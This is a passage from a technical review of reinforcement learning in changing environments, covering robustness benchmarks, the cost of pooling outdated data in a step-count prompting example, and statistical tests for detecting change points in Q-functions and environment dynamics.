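Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trained policies with 20 algorithms on standard simulated robotics tasks, froze them, and tested them under 220 altered configurations, with changes such as different friction or gravity, noisy sensors and delayed actions. Fourteen of the algorithms were "robust" methods, designed to tolerate such changes. Scores fell for both robust and standard methods as the changes grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points on a normalized scale under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. When Chen and colleagues combined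 several changes in two tasks, the strongest offline method and the strongest online method both fell below half their original scores. Among the individual changes, those to the dynamics lowered scores the most.

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single change by running each of 8,000 simulated robot tasks twice per policy. Both runs had the same starting state and the same actions up to a certain moment, when something changed in one of them, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing. The change lowered the success rates of the 14 pretrained policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the policy, 20.8 to 56.1 per cent of the tasks it completed without the change failed with it.

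Average success rates understate how many tasks a policy loses, because some changes help it complete tasks it would otherwise fail. MolmoAct2, the policy with the highest success rate after a change, lost 1,336 tasks this way and gained 264, so its success rate fell by 13.4 points, from 80.3 to 66.9 per cent. Many of the changes in this benchmark also differ from those in the lemma. A shifted camera changes what the robot sees but not the physics, so the policy misreads the state and applies its old rule to it. The benchmark measures shifts, since none of its policies had trained on the altered scenes.

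### What pooling costs in the prompt example

The stale policies in these experiments came from a single earlier environment, but a policy can also be stale when its training data include the change. In the prompt example, the pooled estimate of +164 steps leads the learner to prompt everyone, although each prompt now reduces walking by 200 steps a day.

Dynamic regret is the total reward a policy loses over time compared with one that is always optimal for the current environment. If the designers start using the pooled policy in week 23, each user loses 200 steps a day, or 1,400 a week, and the regret after ten weeks is 14,000 steps per user.

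Retraining on the whole record corrects the error slowly. Suppose the designers retrain every week and keep a small group of users on the coin toss, so that each new week adds as much evidence as each old one. The 16 good weeks add 16 × 300 = 4,800 to the sum of weekly effects and each bad week subtracts 200, so the average reaches zero only after 24 bad weeks, at the end of week 40. By then the dynamic regret of every other user is 18 × 1,400 = 25,200 steps. A longer history lengthens the delay, so after two years of helpful prompts the average would take three years to reach zero.

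*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in simulations of learners that build a model of their environment, small permanent changes to the environment did not justify discarding older data, but larger ones could.

### Why nobody notices

In all of these experiments the researchers caused the change and knew its date. The owners of a policy in use don't know when a change happens, and they can't find out from off-policy evaluation, the check analysts typically rely on before launch. It estimates a policy's value only in the environment that produced the records. If all the records come from the first 16 weeks, it correctly estimates that period's values as 63,000 for always prompting and 60,000 for never prompting. After week 17 the true values are 58,000 and 60,000, which reverses the ranking.

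*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a 2026 simulated trial, describes a similar problem that occurs without any change over time. Researchers often convert irregular hospital records into fixed time intervals before training. A policy trained on such data may do badly at a real bedside, where decisions come at irregular times, and evaluating it on the same converted data may not reveal the failure.

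Once the policy is in use, its owners can see the rewards, but these may not show whether the policy is still right. Average steps might come in at 5,800 a day instead of the expected 6,300. If winter had taken 500 steps off everyone's day, prompting would still be right, because users without a prompt would average only 5,500. But the app now prompts everyone, so there are no unprompted users to compare. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) distinguishes changes in the mix of users, which can be measured because users' characteristics are visible in the new setting, from changes in how the same kind of user responds. The old records contain nothing from which to estimate the second kind of change, so the paper's method is to plan for the worst case within a chosen limit.

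A change in clinicians' behaviour can hint that a policy has lost value. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined records of stroke patients from 20 hospitals, where a 2018 guideline had changed the standard drug treatment. The choices of a model trained on the records from before 2018 matched only 65.4 per cent of the treatments that later patients received. Because doctors had changed their choices, agreement would have dropped even if patients responded to every drug exactly as before, so the figure does not measure lost value.

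### Why pessimism does not protect against change

The conservatism of offline methods, also called pessimism, depends on how rarely an action occurs in the records, not on whether the action still works. Ni and colleagues describe several forms, including penalties on the estimated value of rare actions.

Pessimism can even favour an outdated action because that action has more records. Suppose the app sent prompts in 900 of 1,000 recorded user-weeks, and the learner subtracts a penalty of 3,000/√n from the estimated effect of an action with n records. The penalty is 100 steps a day for sending and 300 for not sending, so sending has an advantage of 200. If prompts now reduce steps by 150 a day, the learner will still choose to send them, even if all 1,000 records date from after the change.

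There is some evidence to the contrary. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested several offline methods under altered rewards and found, to the researchers' surprise, that performance hardly suffered. They attribute this to the tendency of offline methods to tolerate wrong rewards, which earlier work had called a "survival instinct". A plausible reason is that pessimism keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour, which helps if that behaviour was competent. This protection would fail where the recorded behaviour has become harmful, as with the prompts.

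Chen and colleagues suspect that conservatism also limits what robust offline methods can achieve. In their benchmark, two groups of robust online methods improved on their base algorithms by 5.5 and 6.6 points. Three offline methods that train on simulated futures improved on theirs by only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Chen and colleagues say the smaller gain could also arise because fixed datasets cover too few of the test conditions.

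### Policies that change their own environment

The changes described so far come from outside the agent. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls this passive nonstationarity. It calls nonstationarity active when the agent's past actions cause the change, and hybrid when both causes are present.

In their example, a robot performs a task every day by either walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which reduces later rewards for both. Suppose each day of running takes 5 per cent off all later rewards. A robot that always runs collects less than 8 a day from the sixth day on, and about 157 over 30 days, compared with 240 for a robot that always walks. Yet on any given day running still gives 25 per cent more reward than walking, because the wear affects both equally.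 Retraining every night on the latest data won't stop this decline, which the policy itself causes, if the designers assume that the cause is external, because the new policy will choose running again.

Habituation to prompts may work in the same way. The coin toss sent each user about eight prompts in the 16 good weeks. If users tire after eight prompts, rather than after 16 weeks, a policy that prompts every week will tire out a new group in eight weeks, while the records would suggest 16. Chandak and colleagues point out more generally that past data show how the environment changes under the policy that collected them, and that it may change differently under a new policy. Their method estimates how it would change under the new policy, assuming that the way the environment responds to actions stays fixed even as the environment itself changes.

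One policy can also change another's environment. Alegre and colleagues note that a traffic signal that learns to clear its own queue may send more vehicles to the next intersection, where the signal there faces traffic it has not encountered before. This effect seemed minor in their grid, but they expect it to be more visible in more complex networks.

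## Testing whether the optimal Q-function has changed

Before learning a policy from old records, an analyst can check them for a change. Li and colleagues developed a test for this, to their knowledge the first statistically sound one for offline reinforcement learning. It uses a fixed dataset of N subjects followed over T decision times and gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the optimal Q-function stayed the same throughout. Running the test on longer and longer stretches of recent data also gives an estimate of when the latest change happened.

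### Why the Q-function, and what that choice costs

If the optimal Q-function is constant, it is safe to pool data from different dates. Changes in the Q-function are also easier to test for than changes in the dynamics or the optimal policy. The Q-function has a statistical advantage too, because its estimate changes gradually with the data and has an approximately normal error in large samples.

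The drawback is that the test can reject even when the best action has not changed. In the prompt example with γ = 0.9, if winter reduces everyone's daily steps by 500, both optimal Q-values fall by 5,000 and sending the prompt is still better. This change needs no new policy, yet it is easier to detect than users' permanent fatigue, which reverses the best action but lowers the values by only 3,200 and 2,700.

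If the test rejects unnecessarily, the analyst discards old records that might have been useful. Discarding them is no loss if the app's sending rule changed at about the same time, because pooling them with the new records could then mislead the learner, as it did after the step counter's update.

### Fitting the Q-function on both sides of a candidate date

The analyst picks a candidate date u, runs fitted Q-iteration separately on the records up to u and the records after u, and compares the two estimated Q-functions. The date of the change is unknown, so the analyst repeats this for every candidate except those too close to either end, where one side would have too few weeks for a usable estimate. A constant ε sets this margin. With ε = 0.1 and 22 weeks of data, the candidates are the splits after weeks 3 to 19.

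Each regression uses a linear combination of basis functions, which are fixed functions of the state such as polynomials, splines or waves. Every action has its own coefficients, so with two actions and 20 basis functions the analyst estimates 40 numbers. Adding basis functions as the data grow, which is called the method of sieves, lets the fit approximate any smooth Q-function. A 2022 draft by Li and colleagues describes the final coefficients as the solution of an estimating equation, meaning that they make the leftover errors in the Bellman equation average to zero when weighted by each basis function.

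Li and colleagues choose the number of basis functions by cross-validation, since too few distort the estimated Q-function and too many make it noisy. They divide the subjects into five groups, fit the Q-function on four, and measure the squared Bellman error on the fifth. They repeat this with each group held out in turn and keep the number of basis functions with the lowest total error.

### Three ways to measure the difference

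For each candidate there are now two estimated Q-functions, and the test has to reduce their difference to one number. Li and colleagues propose three statistics. All of them use the weight

w(u) = √[u(T − u)] / T

where u is the number of decision times before the split and T is the total number. This is a version of the CUSUM statistic, a standard tool for finding changes in a series of measurements. Write D(a, s) for the absolute difference between the two estimates for action a in state s.

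- The average statistic takes the mean of D over all the states and actions in the records, multiplies it by w(u), and reports the largest result over all candidate dates.
- The maximum statistic is the largest value of w(u) × D(a, s) over all dates, states and actions.
- The normalized statistic divides D(a, s) by its estimated standard error before taking the maximum.

The prompt example shows how they work. Suppose the discount factor is 0, so that the Q-value of an action is the expected number of steps that week, and ignore chance variation. Not sending a prompt is worth 6,000 steps every week, so only the value of sending one differs between periods.

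| Split after week | Value of sending before | Value of sending after | Difference | Weight | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,300 | 6,124 | 176 | 0.419 | 74 |
| 11 | 6,300 | 6,027 | 273 | 0.500 | 136 |
| 14 | 6,300 | 5,925 | 375 | 0.481 | 180 |
| 16 | 6,300 | 5,800 | 500 | 0.445 | 223 |
| 17 | 6,271 | 5,800 | 471 | 0.419 | 197 |
| 19 | 6,221 | 5,800 | 421 | 0.343 | 145 |

The statistic reaches its maximum, 223, at the true date. Splitting at week 11 dilutes the difference by grouping five good weeks with the bad ones, and splitting at week 19 does so by grouping three bad weeks with the good ones.

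The weight w(u) compensates for the standard error varying with the date of the split. With the split after week 16, the earlier calculation gave a standard error of 200 steps for the change in a prompt's effect. That figure combines weeks with and without a prompt, so the standard error for the value of sending alone is 200/√2, or about 141 steps. It would be 126 with the split after week 11, 183 after week 19, and 301 with only one week after the split. Without a weight, the largest difference would often come from a split near the end, where the estimates are least precise. Multiplying by w(u) makes the standard error about 63 for every split, so chance is equally likely to produce a large value at any date.

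The average statistic depends on which actions the records contain. When the app decides by coin toss whether to send a prompt, half of the recorded user-weeks have one, so the average difference at week 16 is 250 and the weighted value is 111. If the app had sent prompts in only a quarter of user-weeks, the weighted value would be 56. Averaging removes some of the noise, but it can also miss a large change in a rare situation.

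The maximum statistic also has trouble with rare situations because their estimates are noisier. If the app sends prompts in one user-week out of ten, the estimated value of sending is about three times as noisy as that of not sending, so the largest difference may come from noise in the rare action even if the real change is in the common one. Dividing each difference by its standard error corrects for this. Li and colleagues note that the standard error is itself an estimate, which adds variability, and they expect the normalized test to detect more real changes but also raise more false alarms.

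### Simulating the null distribution without refitting

The analyst needs to know how large the statistic would get by chance. No standard table lists this, because the statistic is a maximum over many dates, states and actions whose estimates are correlated. Li and colleagues instead simulate it with a multiplier bootstrap, which uses the errors of the fitted Q-functions.

The relevant error is the temporal difference error of a single recorded decision,

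δ = R + γ · max Q(a, S′) − Q(A, S)

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the Q-function had predicted. With γ = 0 it is the difference between a user's step count that week and the average for that action. By the Bellman equation, δ has mean zero if Q is the true optimal Q-function. Li and colleagues prove that, under the null hypothesis, the error of the estimated Q-function is approximately a weighted average of these one-step errors:

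estimate − truth ≈ φ(a, s)ᵀ W⁻¹ × average of [ φ(A, S) δ ]

Here φ is the list of basis functions, and W is the average of φ(A, S)[φ(A, S) − γφ(A*, S′)]ᵀ, where A* is the best action in the next state. The matrix W⁻¹ converts one-step errors into errors in long-run value. With one state and one action, W is 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9 an average one-step error of 10 becomes an error of 100 in the Q-value.

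The bootstrap has four steps:

1. Take the temporal difference errors and the matrix W from each fit that the analyst has already made.
2. Draw a random number from a standard normal distribution for every subject and time, and multiply each temporal difference error by its number.
3. Put the products into the formula above to get a simulated error for each fit. Then compute the statistic from these errors as if they were the estimated Q-functions.
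4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the real one.

The random multipliers have mean zero and variance one, so they keep the size of the errors and remove any systematic pattern. The test uses the same draws for every candidate date, which reproduces the correlation between neighbouring dates.

An ordinary bootstrap would resample the subjects and refit every Q-function in each repetition. With 17 candidate dates there are 34 Q-functions, so 2,000 repetitions would require 68,000 more fits, each with dozens of regressions. The multiplier bootstrap uses only the original 34 fits. In a timing experiment with 100 simulated subjects, Li and colleagues computed each statistic in 35 to 73 milliseconds on average on an Apple M4 Pro chip.

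In the prompt example, the 5 per cent threshold would be roughly three standard errors, or about 190 steps. For a single comparison at a known date it would be 1.96 standard errors, but it is higher here because neither the date nor the action to look at is known in advance. The value of 223 at week 16 exceeds the threshold. With a quarter as many users, the standard error would double and the threshold would rise to about 380, far above 223.

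### What the theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove one result about the test's type-I error (its "size") and another about its power. Both hold as the total number of observations, NT, grows, through either more subjects or longer records. The theory therefore covers a disease registry with thousands of patients and few visits as well as a study of a few patients with very long records.

The size theorem bounds the largest gap between the true distribution of the statistic and the simulated one. For the average and maximum statistics, leaving out logarithms, the gap is at most of the order of

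√L / [(1 − γ)^(3/4) · (εNT)^(1/8)] + L^(−p/d) · √(NT) / (1 − γ)²

where L is the number of basis functions, d is the number of state variables, and p measures smoothness, roughly the number of times the reward function can be differentiated. When both terms shrink to zero, the type-I error approaches the chosen level.

The first term comes from limited data. It shrinks with the eighth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 256 times as many observations if L stays the same. This is an upper bound, and the actual error may fall much faster, but the theorem guarantees little for a small study. The second term comes from approximating the Q-function with a limited set of basis functions. It grows with the sample size, because with more data even a small distortion becomes statistically detectable.

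Both terms shrink only if the number of basis functions grows more slowly than (NT)^(1/4) and faster than (NT)^(d/2p). This is possible only if the smoothness p is greater than 2d, which means above eight for a problem with four state variables. The condition becomes demanding as the number of state variables grows, although Li and colleagues describe their smoothness conditions as mild. It is unnecessary if the transitions, rewards and behaviour policy are all constant, because the distortion is then the same before and after every candidate date and cancels when the analyst subtracts one estimate from the other.

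The power theorem concerns a single change point with one optimal Q-function before it and another after it. Let Δ be the size of the change, measured as an average over the recorded situations for the average statistic and as the largest difference for the other two. For the average and maximum statistics, the power approaches 1 if Δ is much larger than

[ √(L / (εNT)) + L^(−p/d) ] / (1 − γ)²

again leaving out logarithms. Four times as many subjects, or records four times as long, halve the first part of this limit. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 400 at γ = 0.95, so a long horizon makes changes harder to detect unless they also move the Q-function more. For the normalized statistic the factor applies only to the first part, which means that it can detect smaller changes when the basis functions fit poorly. In exchange, the second term of its size bound has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator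 instead of (1 − γ)², so it is more prone to false alarms in the same conditions.

### The assumptions most likely to fail

The theorems assume that the optimal policy is unique. If two actions are equally good, a small change in the data switches the estimated best action, and the normal approximation breaks down. Ties are not unusual in health research, where an intervention may do nothing. If prompts had no effect, every policy would be optimal and the type-I error guarantee would not apply. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the best policy on some of the subjects and running the test on the rest, which reduces power because each step uses less data.

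Li and colleagues also assume an action gap, meaning that the best action beats the second-best by at least some fixed amount in every state. Taken literally, this is very restrictive. Suppose prompts help users who walked little last week and annoy users who walked a lot. Somewhere in between, the benefit passes through zero and the gap vanishes. If the state is continuous, as step counts nearly are, the assumption holds only if the same action is best for everyone, and then there is nothing to personalize. Li and colleagues say that they make the assumption to simplify the proofs, and that with data splitting it is enough for near-ties to be suitably rare.

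The test also assumes coverage, meaning that the records include enough examples of the actions the best policy would take, in the states where it would take them. A randomized trial satisfies this by design, but records from an app that prompts everyone every week do not, because they contain no information about unprompted users. If an owner launches a learned policy without any randomization, the test therefore no longer works on the resulting data.

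The theory also requires the influence of the starting state to fade quickly. If two copies of the environment start in different states and receive the same actions and random events, the expected distance between them must shrink by a fixed proportion at every step. If the proportion is one half, less than 0.1 per cent of the original distance remains after ten steps. Last week's mood and sleep may well behave like this. A running count of messages does not, because if one user has received 20 messages and another has received two, the gap stays at 18 when both receive the same messages from then on. Adding such a count to the state can make a changing environment constant, but the theory then no longer applies.

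Finally, the theorems assume that users are independent. But a rainy week lowers everyone's step count, and adding users does not average this out. The bootstrap draws a separate random number for each user and week, so it would underestimate this shared variation, and the test would reject too often.

### Finding the most recent change

A rejection shows that something changed somewhere in the record, but to learn a policy for the present, the analyst also needs to know how far back the current conditions go. Shi explains in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning in Nonstationary Environments* that including too much old data gives a poor policy and using only the latest data gives a noisy one. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this line of work to support treating detection and the response to it as separate steps.

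Li and colleagues scan backwards from the end of the record:

1. Choose an increasing series of window lengths, such as 5, 6, 7 weeks and so on.
2. Test the most recent window of the shortest length.
3. If the test does not reject, move to the next length.
4. At the first rejection, stop and keep the previous window, the longest one before the rejection. Its start is the estimated date of the latest change.
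5. If no window leads to a rejection, keep the whole record.

To find earlier changes, the analyst can repeat the scan on the data before the estimated date.

A window that passes the test may still contain enough old data to reverse the decision. Consider the prompt example with a threshold of three standard errors for every window, again ignoring chance variation. The last seven weeks include one week from the old conditions, and their largest weighted difference is 1.6 standard errors. This rises to 2.9 for 12 weeks and 3.1 for 13, so the scan keeps the last 12. Those include six good weeks from the old conditions and six bad weeks from the new ones. Their average effect is +50 steps, so the new policy would still prompt everyone. With four times as many users, the scan would reject at seven weeks and keep the last six, and the new policy would prompt no one.

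The scan can also keep too little data, because each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the scan stops at the first alarm. If six windows contain no change, the chance of stopping too early is between 5 and 30 per cent, depending on how correlated the overlapping tests are. The analyst then learns from less data than they could have used, but all of it comes from current conditions.

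Another set of slides, Shi's *Reinforcement Learning in Possibly Nonstationary Environment*, describes a variant of the scan that is less sensitive to a stray result. If the record contains only one change, longer windows include more data from before it, so the significant p-values should fall steadily. The variant therefore fits a monotone curve to the p-values (isotonic regression) and stops where the curve crosses the threshold. The published procedure uses the unsmoothed p-values.

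With several changes, the p-values can fall and then rise, forming a U, as the test includes more past weeks. Suppose prompts add 300 steps in weeks 1 to 8, subtract 200 in weeks 9 to 14 during an exam period, and add 300 again in weeks 15 to 22. With the original number of users, the largest weighted difference is 2.1 standard errors for the last 10 weeks, 3.1 for the last 14, 2.1 for the last 18, and 1.6 for the whole record. Weeks 1 to 8 resemble the latest weeks, so including them brings the averages on the two sides of any split closer together.

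Li and colleagues interpret a U shape as evidence of at least two changes, with conditions after the latest one similar to those before the earlier one. A single test of the whole record can be misleading in this situation, and in this example it would probably miss both changes. The backward scan is more likely to detect a change because it reaches the 14-week window before the whole record. If it rejects there, it discards the early weeks, although they could have helped in learning the current policy.

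### Simulations with a known change point

Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 time points, 25 or 100 subjects, and a change at time 50. The state was a single number S, and a coin toss chose between actions 0 and 1. They ran four scenarios:

- The reward changes abruptly. It is −1.5 × A × S before time 50 and A × S afterwards, so action 1 first pays off when the state is negative and later when it is positive.
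- The reward makes the same change gradually, ending at time 50.
- The transitions change abruptly. The next state is −0.5 × A × S plus noise before time 50 and 0.5 × A × S plus noise afterwards, while the reward function stays the same.
- The transitions make that change gradually.

They set the discount factor to 0.9 or 0.95 and ran each scenario 100 times, with 2,000 bootstrap draws per test. The windows covered the last 25 to 75 time points, in steps of five. Windows of up to 50 points contain no change, so rejections there are false alarms, while rejections in longer windows are correct detections.

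Their basis functions were random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly drawn frequencies. To make the result depend less on the draw, they ran each test with four different sets of features. They combined the four p-values by taking a low quantile, here roughly the smallest, and multiplying it by ten, up to a maximum of 1. Significance at the 5 per cent level therefore requires a smallest p-value of about 0.005 or less.

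All three tests kept the type-I error under control in every scenario. This is a fairly coarse check, because with 100 runs an observed false alarm rate has a standard error of about two percentage points when the true rate is 5 per cent. In all these scenarios the two actions are equally good when S is 0, so the tests worked even though the data violate the strict action-gap assumption.

Power rose with the length of the window and the number of subjects. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones, most clearly in the 55-point window with 25 subjects. That window includes only five time points from before the change was complete, and a gradual change has mostly happened by the start of the window. With 25 subjects, the maximum and normalized tests had slightly more power than the average test. With 100 subjects, the power of the three tests was indistinguishable.

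The estimated dates clustered at 50 in two of the scenarios. In the other two they were more spread out, especially with 25 subjects, but most were still close to 50. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the change was abrupt or gradual. However, they describe the changes in the first two scenarios as abrupt, while by their own definitions the abrupt changes are in the first and third. The difference might therefore depend on whether the rewards or the transitions changed.

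Another simulation imitated the study of medical interns, with 100 subjects, 50 time points, several state variables and an abrupt change in the transitions at time 25. The tests had high power in windows that began before the change and controlled false alarms in windows that began well after it. But they rejected too often in the window that began exactly at the change. Li and colleagues attribute this to the first few states after a change, which are still far from their usual range under the new conditions. The effect faded after about five time points, so the estimated change point was typically 30 instead of 25, and the scan discarded five usable time points.

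Any two of the three tests reached the same conclusion in more than 95 per cent of runs in most scenarios. When they disagree, Li and colleagues recommend the average or maximum test for scientific questions, where a false discovery does more harm, and the normalized test for learning a policy, where missing a change does more harm than discarding some data. Analysts can also combine the three p-values. Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests, raised too many false alarms. The Cauchy combination method, which allows for dependence, and the quantile rule described above both controlled the false-alarm rate as the sample grew, and their power was similar to or better than that of each test alone.

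## Testing the transitions and rewards directly

An analyst can also test directly whether the environment's transition and reward functions have changed. This test is model-based because it estimates how the next state and reward depend on the current state and action. The Q-function test is model-free because it estimates long-run values without first estimating those functions.

The transition function is hard to estimate when the state has many variables. Li and colleagues point out that even if the next state is normally distributed, a state with d variables requires d means and a d × d matrix of variances and covariances, all of which may depend on the current state and action. For the 14 measurements in the OVISS study, that makes 14 means and 105 distinct variances and covariances.

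### Comparing one model with two

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning*, use a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether two models explain the records much better than one:

1. Choose a form for the model, such as a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state and action.
2. Fit the model once to all the records in a recent window.
3. Pick a candidate date, and fit the model separately to the records before and after it.
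4. Compute the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the records are under the two separate models than under the single one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every date that is not too close to either end of the window, and keep the largest ratio.

Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the test reports a shift only if the largest ratio exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues find the threshold by simulating random noise 2,000 times, computing the matching statistic each time, and taking the value that only 1 per cent of the simulations exceed. The test covers rewards if the state includes them, as it does in their mobile health example.

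In the prompt example, the average step count in weeks with a prompt differs by 500 before and after week 16, with a standard error of 141. For normally distributed step counts with a known variance, the log-likelihood ratio is half the square of 500/141, or about 6.25, so the records are about 500 times more probable under two models than under one. The earlier threshold of three standard errors corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 4.5, so the test detects a change. In this simple case, the statistic is a squared CUSUM statistic.

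### When only the behaviour policy has changed

Some tests avoid modelling the transitions by tracking the overall distribution of the records. One of these, online Dirichlet change point detection (ODCP; Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2020), applies a likelihood-ratio test to the joint distribution of states and rewards, ignoring the actions. Li and colleagues criticize ODCP because it may react to a change in the behaviour policy.

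The reason is that three things determine how often a state s and a reward r occur together:

P(s, r) = P(s) × Σₐ b(a | s) × P(r | s, a)

Here P(s) is the mix of states, b is the behaviour policy, and P(r | s, a) is the environment's reward distribution. A change in any of them can alter the left-hand side. With enough users, the test will therefore report a change even if the app only sends prompts more often.

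The same test can also miss a change that reverses the best action. Suppose a coin toss assigns each patient to one of two treatments, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the rewards then swap. Half the patients earn 1 and half earn 0 both before and after the swap, so the distribution of states and rewards stays the same. A test that ignores the actions cannot detect the change, however much data it has.

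A sounder null hypothesis is that the outcome, given the state and the action, does not depend on the date. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) uses this hypothesis for settings where earlier treatments do not affect later participants, such as a short trial of job-search assistance. The method also covers reinforcement learning if the analyst treats each episode as one time step, with its actions as a single treatment and its rewards as a single response. In the prompt example, each user's 22 weeks would then count as one observation. The test could compare users who enrolled in different years, but it could not detect a change in week 17.

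### Double robustness

Accounting for the state and action removes the confusion only if the model is right. Suppose sedentary users always walk 4,000 steps a day and active users always walk 8,000. The first half of the records is split equally between the two groups, and the second half is 90 per cent active. A model that ignores activity levels predicts 6,800 steps for everyone. Actual steps average 6,000 in the first half and 7,600 in the second, so the analyst would report a change of 1,600 steps although no user's behaviour has changed.

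A second model can correct this. It predicts, from a user's activity level, the probability that a record comes from the second half, which is 1/6 for sedentary users and 9/14 for active ones. The analyst then computes, for each record,

(steps − predicted steps) × (D − predicted probability)

where D is 1 for records from the second half and 0 for the others, and averages the result over all records. The first factor is still wrong, by −2,800 for sedentary users and +1,200 for active ones. But the second factor averages zero within each group, so the overall average is zero and there is no false alarm. If the step model is right and the probability model is wrong, the average is again zero. If everyone really walked 500 fewer steps in the second half, it would be about −100 with both models right.

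A procedure with this property is doubly robust, meaning it stays valid if either of its two models is correct. If both are wrong, the false signal is the product of their errors. In the example, ignoring activity levels in both models gives an average of 400 instead of 0. Reducing each error to a tenth of its size lowers that average to 4.

*A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Shi and Wu, 2023) develops a doubly robust, model-based test for offline reinforcement learning that checks whether the transition and reward functions stay constant and estimates change points. The test tolerates errors in the models, controls the type-I error, and has high power, especially when the state has many variables. Double robustness suits such problems partly because the resulting error depends on the product of the models' errors, which helps when any single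 model of a high-dimensional state is likely to be imprecise.

In simulations, the test did better than other methods at finding change points and at producing policies with high long-term reward in high-dimensional, changing environments. Wang and colleagues designed it for settings with some degree of homogeneity, so differences between subjects remain a problem.

### Checking the Markov property first

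All these tests of the environment rely on the Markov property, as the Q-function test does. The property fails if the state leaves out something important, so an analyst should check the state for omissions before testing for change.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) provides a test of the Markov property, under which the past and the future are independent given the present. The test uses the current state and action to predict both the next state and the previous state and action. It then multiplies the errors of the two predictions and averages the products. If the Markov property holds, the average should be zero, because the past should not help explain the error in predicting the next state from the present. The test is doubly robust, so it remains valid if one of the two prediction models is wrong.

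The test predicts sines and cosines of the states at many frequencies, because the averages of these functions over all frequencies completely determine a distribution. If it predicted the states themselves, the average product of the errors would reveal only linear relationships. The test fits its predictions on one part of the data and measures their errors on another, so that overfitting does not distort the result.

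The Markov test itself assumes a fixed behaviour policy that depends only on the current state, and a distribution of states that does not change over time. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also presents the test under the assumption of stationarity. Tests for change rely on the Markov property, so using this test to check that property means assuming that there has been no change.

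A change in the environment can therefore look like a missing variable. In the prompt example, a user whose steps fell after last week's prompt is more likely to be in weeks 17 to 22, when prompts backfire. So last week's response helps predict this week's, even if the Markov property holds within each period. A Markov test on all 22 weeks could reject the property for this reason alone.

One option is to run the Markov test on a short recent stretch of data, where a change is less likely. If the test rejects the Markov property, the analyst can add variables to the state, such as measurements from earlier weeks, which Hu and colleagues consider likely to make the property hold. Once the state passes, the analyst can test the full record for change. However, the test has little power on a short stretch, so passing it is weak evidence that the state is complete.

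### Subjects who differ and change at different times

The tests for change also pool subjects, which assumes they all follow the same dynamics and change on the same date. Hu and colleagues call an environment doubly inhomogeneous if its dynamics vary both over time and between subjects. For example, medical interns work different shifts and may tire of prompts at different times. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus probably spread more slowly among people with priority for vaccination, until the others were also vaccinated and the two groups became alike.

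Pooling subjects can hide such changes completely. In one of their simulations, which has 50 time points, two groups of 25 subjects start with opposite dynamics. The second group's dynamics reverse at time 15 and the first group's at time 35. The population is therefore the same mixture before time 15 and after time 35, although every subject's dynamics have reversed.

The method of Hu and colleagues assumes that at the end of the record the subjects fall into a few groups, each with its own dynamics, which have been constant for some time. It assumes nothing about how similar the members of a group were before that. The method alternates between finding the groups and finding their latest change points:

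1. Guess how many recent time points are free of change, and how many groups there are.
2. Using only those recent records, assign subjects to groups so that each group's fitted model makes its members' records as probable as possible. Each subject has equal weight, however many records they contribute.
3. In each group, run the backward scan with the likelihood-ratio test to find the longest recent window without a detected change.
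4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing, or at most ten times.

The analyst runs this procedure with several starting guesses and several numbers of groups, then chooses the result with the highest information criterion. The criterion is the sum over subjects of the average log-likelihood of their recent records, minus K log N, where K is the number of groups and N the number of subjects. Without the second term, more groups would nearly always seem better, because each extra model improves the fit. With 50 subjects, each group lowers the criterion by about 3.9 through this term.

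All members of a group share one window, which begins at the latest change of any member, so a single subject who changes late reduces the usable data for the whole group. This is a compromise, since estimating a separate date for every subject would be much noisier.

A starting window that is too short does less harm than one that is too long, because the long one mixes old and new dynamics. The short one still contains only current dynamics, as long as it is a fixed share of the record. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small fraction of the record.

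Grouping also makes smaller changes detectable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a test on one subject with T time points can detect changes much larger than 1/√T, while a test on N similar subjects can detect changes much larger than 1/√(NT). With 25 subjects, this threshold is five times lower. Finding the groups is harder than finding the dates of the changes because subjects, unlike dates, have no natural order. If records stay short, some subjects end up in the wrong group no matter how many subjects there are. The method therefore suits long records better than a registry with thousands of patients and a handful of visits each.

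Hu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with abrupt and gradual changes. Starting from random dates, or from the assumption of no change, gave poor estimates in some cases. When the true dates were added as a starting guess, choosing by the information criterion gave results very close to those from the true dates alone, and the right number of groups. Analysts with real data don't know the true dates, so the experiment shows that the criterion can be used to select a good starting guess, but not how often one will be available.

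In a longer simulation, the method updated its policies every 25 time points while the two groups merged, split or swapped dynamics. Its average reward was similar to that of a policy learned with the true groups and dates. Policies that ignored the changes over time, the differences between subjects, or both did significantly worse.

Another simulation imitated a study of medical interns, with three groups of 50 subjects and 26 time points. When the changes were large, the method usually found the groups and dates exactly. When they were small, the estimated windows were off by about 20 per cent on average, and the agreement between estimated and true groups was only a little over 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For medium changes, results depended mainly on whether the criterion chose the right number of groups.

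### Evaluating a policy when people and weeks differ

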